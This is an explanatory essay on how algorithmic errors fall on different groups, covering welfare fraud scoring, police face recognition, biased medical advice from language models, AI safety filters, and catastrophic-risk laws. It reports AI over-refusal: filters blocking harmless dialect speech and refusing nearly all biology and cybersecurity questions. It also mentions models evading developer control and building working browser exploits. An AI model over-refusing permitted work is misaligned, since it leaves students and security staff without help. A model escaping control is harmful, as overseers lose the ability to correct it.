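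The algorithm selected the families, but being selected ruined them because of the repayment rules and years of failed complaints. Under the same rules, a fairer model would still have ruined people, but they would have come from a wider range of groups.

Amsterdam tried to avoid bias in its Smart Check model, which scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics that did not include gender, nationality or age. Applicants with high scores were referred to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit their homes, though being flagged did not mean rejection. The city gave outside reporters the model and aggregate results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the first version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

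| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

This is an example, in real data, of the conflict Chouldechova described. The figures imply that investigators judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this sample, and 47 percent of the Dutch ones, to be worth investigating. It is unknown whether those judgements were fair.

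The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This sensible choice is close to how environmental researchers compare average exposure. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap between the groups on the test data.

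The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The extra flags probably came from a cut-off score that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. Nobody has explained the reversal, and with so few applications, some of it may be chance.

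Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting to correct for nationality also widened that gap. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The theorem rules out satisfying all the fairness measures at once, but a more accurate model can still improve several of them together.

The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. A 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates had told it to stop in March 2022, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. City staff had acted on some of the council's points, dropping variables such as age, but the council had no power to stop the experiment. Its members worried more about payments that lagged behind living costs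 and about officials' distrust of claimants, problems that no choice of fairness measure addresses.

### Where police use face recognition

Choosing whose faces, claims or applications to run through an algorithm is like choosing where to put a landfill, and that choice can matter more than the algorithm's accuracy.

In a typical police search, software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a gallery of stored photographs, such as mugshots, and gives each a similarity score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software, explains how false matches add up in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025):

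False positives = who gets searched × how often the software confuses two people × who is in the gallery

Over-policing therefore increases a group's false matches in two ways, by adding more of its members' photographs to the police gallery and by prompting more searches for suspects from that group. Suppose the software confuses any two people from the same group once in a million comparisons, and never confuses people from different groups. The gallery holds photographs of 80,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. Police run 4,000 searches for suspects from the first group and 1,000 for suspects from the second, and none of these suspects is in the gallery. The first group gets about 320 false matches (4,000 × 80,000 ÷ 1,000,000) and the second gets 20. With four times the photographs and four times the searches, the first group gets 16 times the false matches, even though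 the software is equally accurate for both groups.

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, mainly in stores in disproportionately non-white areas. Acting on false matches, staff followed and confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

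Police in London scan passing crowds with live cameras and compare the faces with a watchlist. Research by Zoë Garbett, a Green politician, found that over half of these deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city's average, according to the London Assembly. This is weak evidence that the deployments are unequally sited unless we know what share of all areas is above the average. The police's own figures, reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, are more informative. They show 962 arrests after live deployments in the year to September 2025 and only ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the ten people were Black. Even if half of everyone scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 18.

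The Metropolitan Police point to independent tests that found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the settings they use (Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The two findings could both be right if the watchlist contains many Black people, because Black passers-by would then be more likely to resemble someone on it. The absolute burden is also small, and officers did not stop four of the ten people. But in an earlier wrongful stop, officers held a man for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest although he had shown several identity documents, the South West Londoner reports.

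### How accurate face recognition has become

The modern debate began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, though people still cite these numbers as error rates for police face recognition.

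The Federation of American Scientists reports that the error rate in NIST's identification test, which matches mugshots to a large gallery, fell fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The best system missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches, at settings that produced a false match about once in 300. But it missed about 18 times as many people when it had to match pictures taken at a kiosk, and a hooded face on a security camera is much harder to match than a kiosk picture.

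Gaps between groups are now mostly in false positives, which can get innocent people arrested. In NIST's March 2025 data, the ten best systems for comparing pairs of photographs had false positive rates that were on average 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. These ratios may exaggerate the difference, since cameras and labelling errors also vary between countries. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap is about 1.5-fold in practice.

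Products also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. NIST compares one algorithm whose estimated false match rate is about 4 times higher for West African women than for European women with another whose rate is about 60 times higher. A police force that buys an algorithm with a large gap therefore can't blame the state of the technology.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that British police use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. At one of the lower settings, searches for white people produced a false match 0.04 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people (Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*). The combined figure for Black people hides a large difference between women, at 9.9 percent, and men, at 0.4 percent, according to a news report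 in the AI Incident Database.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026)). Most are Black, but several of the more recently publicised cases involve white people. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. These cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and nobody has published how many were mistakes.

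Kimberlee Williams's case shows that the software's error rate may have little effect on the harm that results. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and sent back the name of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, where the fraud took place. Detectives compared the two faces, thought they looked alike and got a warrant. Yu and Wessler note in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma at the time.

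She spent six months in jail in 2021 and lost her job. Montgomery County dropped its charges in October, but two other counties had also charged her based on the same match, and she stayed in jail until December (ACLU of Maryland).

Asking a person to check a facial recognition match is a poor safeguard. The software selects the person in the photo gallery who looks most like the suspect, so an innocent person it selects will usually resemble the suspect to a detective or witness too. At least seven of the known wrongful arrests followed a photo line-up that included the person the software had selected. Many police searches return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the real suspect isn't in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, and only ordinary detective work, such as checking an alibi, can clear them.

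### Language models in emergency medicine

Language models raise a different measurement problem because their open-ended advice has no single error rate. Researchers can instead change one detail about a person and see whether the advice changes. This also avoids the base-rate problem, since the rest of the case stays the same.

Omar, Soffer, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. They gave each model 32 versions of every case, one with no social details and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. They compared the more than 1.7 million answers with doctors' judgements and with the models' answers to the version without social details.

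The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. This fits the usual pattern of less care for poorer people, but the models were also more likely to send patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care or to recommend invasive procedures for them. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. Unneeded treatment also burdens patients, and an audit that looked only for denied care would have missed it.

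The experiment shows that the labels caused the differences in advice, but not how many patients are harmed, because a doctor may ignore the advice and real notes seldom state a patient's identity so plainly. Developers have also replaced all nine models, so the figures may be out of date. A hospital could still run the same test on any new model before buying it.

### Whether human decisions are worse

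The alternative to a biased algorithm is usually a biased person, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. People are worse at recognising faces of other races than of their own, and current software recognises faces more accurately than a typical person does. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city knows this only because it measured the caseworkers for comparison while building Smart Check. After stopping the pilot, it returned to relying on caseworkers, and it has postponed a promised report on their biases several times.

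This is a good argument for measuring human decisions, and against assuming that cancelling an algorithm protects anyone. An algorithm is also easier to test and correct. Nobody can ask a doctor to assess 32 otherwise identical versions of each of 1,000 patients. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of a bias affecting many hospitals by changing what one program predicted.

Human prejudice is a weaker argument for deploying algorithms than it may seem. Caseworkers have different prejudices, so a person treated unfairly by one may do better with the next. When every office uses the same software, that person can be treated unfairly at all of them. Algorithms also seldom replace human judgement entirely. In the US arrests, the software's suggestion influenced the detective, so the errors of both could combine. The useful comparison is between the whole process with the software and the whole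 process without it, including how quickly mistakes are corrected in each. Amsterdam came closest to making that comparison, and the process with the software did not perform better.

### When audits and appeals change outcomes

Publicly naming companies in an audit can push them to reduce their error rates. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies from *Gender Shades* and found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named still had error rates of 22.5 and 31.4 percent for this group. The comparison suggests that embarrassment contributed to the improvement, although it was not a controlled experiment.

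An audit that stays inside government is easier to ignore. British police forces complained that a more accurate version of their search system gave them fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to use the version they knew was biased (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The data protection regulator, the ICO, says it learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city had told the public what it was testing, and the official in charge was willing to cancel the project over a bad result.

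Rules about how police use face recognition matches also need consequences when they are broken. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, already treated matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective there arrested over a false match. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. Detroit went further in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had also wrongfully arrested. Its officers can no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into law.

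A right of appeal can reduce harm almost as much as better software. In the tenant-screening example, halving the error rate would cut group A's burden from $540,000 to $270,000, while correcting half of the errors in time, instead of a tenth, would cut it to $300,000. But an appeal helps only if people know that software was involved, can afford to challenge the decision and get an answer before the loss is permanent. A father in Jacksonville, Florida, lost $45,000 over a wrongful arrest linked to face recognition, and a police report on the case remained after a judge ordered it expunged (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*).

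Appeals can widen the gap between groups if mostly better-off people use them. An agency can reduce that risk by continuing payments until it decides the appeal, so that delay costs the agency instead of the claimant. It can also track how often each group's appeals succeed. If one group wins far more often than others, the agency should look for the errors those appeals corrected among people who never appealed.

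## Who pays for the safety filters built into AI products

A safety filter, like a fraud score, can block something harmless or let something harmful through. A wrongful block burdens the person who was writing or asking, and harm that gets through falls on whoever it reaches, often someone from the same community.

### One threshold, two kinds of failure

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through.

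Most filters score each item and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose group A writes in a dialect whose ordinary words resemble insults, so its messages get high scores. Group B writes in a language that hardly appeared in the filter's training data, so nearly all its messages, including threats, get low scores. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold for blocking | A: harmless blocked | A: harm missed | B: harmless blocked | B: harm missed |
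|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 60% |
| 70 | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 80% |

At a threshold of 50, the filter harms group A mainly by blocking its speech and group B mainly by failing to protect it from abuse. Raising the threshold to 70 frees most of A's speech but exposes both groups to more abuse. Lowering it to 30 protects B better but blocks half of what A says. The company could set a separate threshold for each group, but a dialect is hard to detect reliably, and only a better filter would reduce both wrongful blocking and missed abuse.

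The same filter can make different errors in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier in 11 languages with a threshold of 0.5 in each. Its typical score for a harmless test sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. In Portuguese it wrongly flagged 58 percent of harmless sentences and missed 25 percent of hateful ones. In French it wrongly flagged 42 percent and missed 54 percent.

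### Harmless speech that filters block

The best-known evidence of wrongful blocking concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, part of the problem was the labels in the training data. When Sap's team told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

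Newer filters still confuse the form of a sentence with its purpose. Sabadin and colleagues used sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless ones looked like hate, for example because they quoted an insult in order to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. These are the results for two filters released in 2025:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
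|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The filters often wrongly flag sentences in every language tested, but they miss hate speech mainly in Arabic and Hindi. An audit that counted only wrongful flags would rank Hindi speakers as the best treated, although the filters protect them least. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65 percent of sentences that replied to hate speech, and 52 percent of English sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur about their own group.

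These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the test sentences were deliberately difficult. The filters were also built to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing filters. However, the test sentences are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

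Leading chatbots now seldom refuse harmless questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on benign but sensitive requests in seven languages. The model refused none of them without added instructions, and 0.34 percent with the standing instructions used on Anthropic's website. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.7 to 99.5 percent, a gain that easily justifies the few extra refusals. However, these figures combine all seven languages, so a problem in one of them might not show in the average.

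Anthropic ran those tests without the public product's extra filters, which block far more. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the previous version passed about 8 percent of its tasks to a weaker model, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says it accepts blocking some harmless work as a safety margin, and that version 5.1 blocks less by mistake than version 5 did at launch. This burden falls on biology students and security staff, who may have plenty of power in other respects.

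### Text removed before training

Developers also filter the text a model learns from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's makers had dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list included "sex" as well as slurs, so the filter removed sex education pages along with pornography. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. Website owners aren't told when their pages are filtered out, so this exclusion is harder to notice than a chatbot's refusal to answer a question.

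Stranisci and colleagues tested that list, three other training filters and three current chatbot filters on English sentences from the web. The C4 list flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 38 and 22 percent for Meta's Llama Guard, and 68 and 44 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard also flagged 30 percent of sentences that mentioned women and 19 percent of those that mentioned men. One filter, a list of slurs, flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than those that mentioned cisgender people.

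These percentages don't apply to ordinary text, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged. Llama Guard flagged 96 percent of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26 percent for other regions. But the C4 list had caught 99 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of them may have come from pornographic pages. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show that filters delete nearly every mention of Guatemala.

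Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the training filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the result is more reliable as evidence that filters remove too much than as an estimate of how much.

### Protection in languages other than English

An early study from 2024, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in widely used ones, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards.

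For the best models, that gap has mostly closed. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated the 2024 test on 13 newer models in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2 percent in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the less-resourced languages. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 percentage points worse, Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points worse. (Lee and colleagues write that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point, which their own figure for Gemini contradicts.)

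African languages show the same split between models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu. It used country-specific scenarios that native speakers had checked, and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it handled safety and risk.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
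| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring and may have favoured the top-ranked OpenAI model, but such a bias can't explain gaps of over 40 points between two languages in the same model. Small open models are cheap and can run on modest computers, so a clinic or start-up with little money may well choose one. Its users would get much weaker protection in Hausa than customers of the best commercial model get.

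Some models also look safer than they are. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would score these failures as good behaviour. The same models would presumably garble their answers to harmless questions too, so their users would get neither protection nor help.

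Safety filters have improved less evenly across languages than the leading chatbots have. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well filters ranked hateful sentences above similar but harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 across nine languages, and the larger one averaged 0.81. But Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi in Latin letters stayed at 0.54, so the gap between languages widened.

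Many safety tests would miss such problems. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, found that claims of multilingual coverage "routinely dissolve" when someone inspects a single language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that prompts adapted to local circumstances expose failures that translated prompts do not. Small tests can also show a gap that does not exist. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter has the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages, and researchers test 100 items in each, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages will still differ by about 9 points on average.

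Closing the gap need not be very expensive. Azime and colleagues trained a filter on their African data that was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. Fine-tuning one small chatbot on the same data raised its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 percent.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe

A developer usually starts with a written policy that lists forbidden kinds of content. Raters then apply the policy to the examples that train the filter. Both steps involve choices about values.

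A filter's policy has a large effect on what it flags. Stranisci and colleagues ran three chatbot filters on sentences that no training filter had flagged. Sixty-nine percent of the sentences Llama Guard flagged as unsafe concerned intellectual property or privacy, which feature heavily in Meta's policy. Twenty-three percent of those Qwen3Guard flagged were labeled "politically sensitive". In Anthropic's tests, graders marked down answers that refused to name a dose of an illegal drug but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic calls this grading deliberately conservative, though a nurse at a needle exchange might consider the same answers good advice.

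Raters also disagree with one another. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo and colleagues, describes the leading dataset on this disagreement, which has more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) analysed a part of it with 123 raters per conversation and found agreement of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a similar dataset of AI-generated images, with 31,980 responses from people in 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. Agreement there was also 0.24.

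Raters' backgrounds explain some of this disagreement, but less than one might expect. In the DICES data, demographics only weakly predicted ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that religious leaning, age and sexuality affected toxicity scores most in a separate set of 107,620 comments. The image study *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women and men gave different harm scores. The difference hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, so it did not come simply from women reacting to pictures of women.

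Raters' beliefs can affect their judgments more than their identity does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, while their own race made no difference. A company that hires raters by demographic quota could therefore still end up with a biased filter. Some of the disagreement among raters may also come from error or confusing instructions, as the DICES researchers acknowledge.

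Quotas still matter because a group with no raters has no influence. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark meant to reflect many cultures, used 12 raters for India. The four Tamil speakers and the four Hindi speakers were all Hindu, in a country with around 200 million Muslims. Even DICES has few raters from some groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 15 Black raters among the 119 in the larger part of DICES.

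Majority voting can then discard what a minority of raters noticed. If three of ten raters belong to the group that a message insults, and only those three call it harmful, the usual rule labels the message safe. The developer could instead keep all ten ratings and look at how each group voted. That would not settle who is right, but the developer would know that the raters disagreed.

### Identity checks and restricted models

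Some safety measures control who may use a product. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the account's age and active hours, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). Users OpenAI flags as under 18 get a restricted version until they prove their age with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on where they live. In August, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to filter out content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders, according to Koh's *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026). California has since extended its age-check laws to chatbots, according to McConvey's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (2026).

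Age checks could protect children from serious harm, but the burden falls on adults whom the system mistakes for children and who can't prove their age. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system wrongly flags 2 percent of adults in every group, and that 3 percent of citizens but 25 percent of refugees lack an acceptable document. Then 0.06 percent of citizens and 0.5 percent of refugees would be limited to the restricted version, so refugees would be affected at about eight times the rate of citizens. Calculating the real ratio would require companies to publish how many adults fail or abandon the check, by country and type of document.

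Since April 2025, developers who build products on OpenAI's most advanced models have had to verify their organisation with a physical identity document. Ifeng says digital identity cards and driving licences on a phone don't count. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. These rules make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but they also exclude a developer whose passport has expired and whose government now issues identity cards by app.

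Access to the most powerful models may also require an institutional affiliation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In one test, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 98 percent of trials. Such attacks could harm anyone, including people who have never used AI.

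An online commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, argues that critics should compare Fable with the weaker Opus model, not with Mythos, because without filters the public would have got only Opus. This is a good answer to the complaint that Fable is sometimes blocked, but it doesn't address who passes the vetting. A large university can easily show that its biologists are legitimate, while a small laboratory in a poor country may struggle to. Small organisations also need to defend their computers, and Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive coding work than Opus 5 does. A restriction by nationality would be harsher still, because an applicant can renew a passport or join an institution but can't easily change citizenship.

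### Whether the protection is worth the blocking

Developers can fairly reply that filters protect the groups people abuse most. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) sent 800 hateful requests to three models from 2024, changing only the group targeted. The models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans, and least often for groups such as men, Americans and the French. Khorramrouz and Levy call this a bias, since French people can be insulted too, but several of the groups with the most refusals do face a lot of abuse.

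A filter that is sensitive to identity words can wrongly block harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues found that a keyword filter caught hate without slurs largely because it reacted to words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. The same filter may therefore give a transgender user more protection from abuse but also more trouble when they write about their own life.

Judging a filter's net effect on a group requires counting both the abuse it stops and the harmless messages it blocks, using the group's real messages. Suppose a group sends and receives a million messages, 1 percent of them abusive. A filter that stops 90 percent of the abuse and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest prevents 9,000 abusive messages and blocks 19,800 harmless ones. It is worth having if an abusive message does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful block. For a second group with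 the same number of messages and rate of abuse, the filter stops only 40 percent of the abuse and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest, so an abusive message would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

A platform could measure its filter's effects by randomly assigning users to one of two thresholds that it already considers acceptable. Native speakers from each community would check samples of what the filter blocked and what it let through. The platform would also ask users how much abuse they received and record how many stopped posting. It would have to separate the results by language and group.

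## What rules on catastrophic risk cover and leave out

The new US state laws on the most capable AI models cover catastrophic risk, which they define by the size of a harm, its cause and the model involved. So a developer whose safety filter fails to protect Hausa speakers does not break these laws.

### The definitions in California and New York

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a harm is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

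- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law does not cover lawful activity by the federal government or information that people could find elsewhere. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Companies that train one and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model.

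New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost identical definitions. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

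These laws exclude some harms because of their type, not just their size. In California and New York, developers must report even one death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a frontier model, but they have no such duty when biased decisions hurt people, however many are affected.

Some provisions could still help people whose harms fall outside the definition. Developers must list the languages a model supports and give the public a way to contact them. But they don't have to report how safe the model is in each language, so a company could list Hausa without disclosing safety gaps like those Azime and colleagues measured. Members of the public can report critical incidents, but both states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries. The RAISE Act also gives injured people no right to sue, unlike the Clean Air Act, which the NAACP is using in Southaven.

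### What a single-incident threshold does

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a threshold of more than 100 people killed or injured in "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Assembly committee analysis gave the same number. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, the threshold had dropped to 50 and the harm had to come from a single incident. These changes made it easier for a disaster in one place to qualify, but harder for a pattern of smaller harms to do so.

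These invented cases show how the final definition works:

| Case | Harm | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to people who release nerve gas in a station | 60 deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives bad advice in 1,000 emergency departments over a year | 600 deaths | Probably not | No | No |
| A model gives bad advice to one hospital during a mass poisoning | 60 deaths | Yes | No | No |
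| An unsupervised model steals $600 from each of 2 million people | $1.2 billion | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

SB 53 would not cover 600 victims of one faulty model's bad medical advice, because such advice is not on the law's list of conduct. This would be true even if a lawyer argued that the model's release was a single incident, a term the law does not define.

Air pollution from US data centres already causes this kind of scattered harm. Han and colleagues estimated that it caused roughly 430 deaths in 2023.

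The property threshold is also harder to reach in poor places than in rich ones. An attack on homes worth $500,000 each would cause $1 billion in damage by destroying 2,000 of them. If the homes were worth $100,000 each, it would have to destroy 10,000. The threshold for deaths and injuries counts everyone equally.

### Which models count

These laws don't cover most of the systems behind the algorithmic errors described earlier, however much harm those systems do. Amsterdam's fraud model needed a tiny fraction of the threshold of 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 8B, which had one of the widest safety gaps between English and African languages, is also far below that threshold.

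The threshold may even miss some of the most capable models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes the later stages of training. If so, California's rule that fine-tuning counts toward the total would not bring those models over the threshold.

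California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to be covered. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can choose to follow the code to meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation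 of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The code gives discrimination and environmental damage as examples. But a risk counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Discrimination will often not be specific to those capabilities, because cheap and old models discriminate too. Trauma among data workers in Kenya would probably not count as a significant impact on the EU market.

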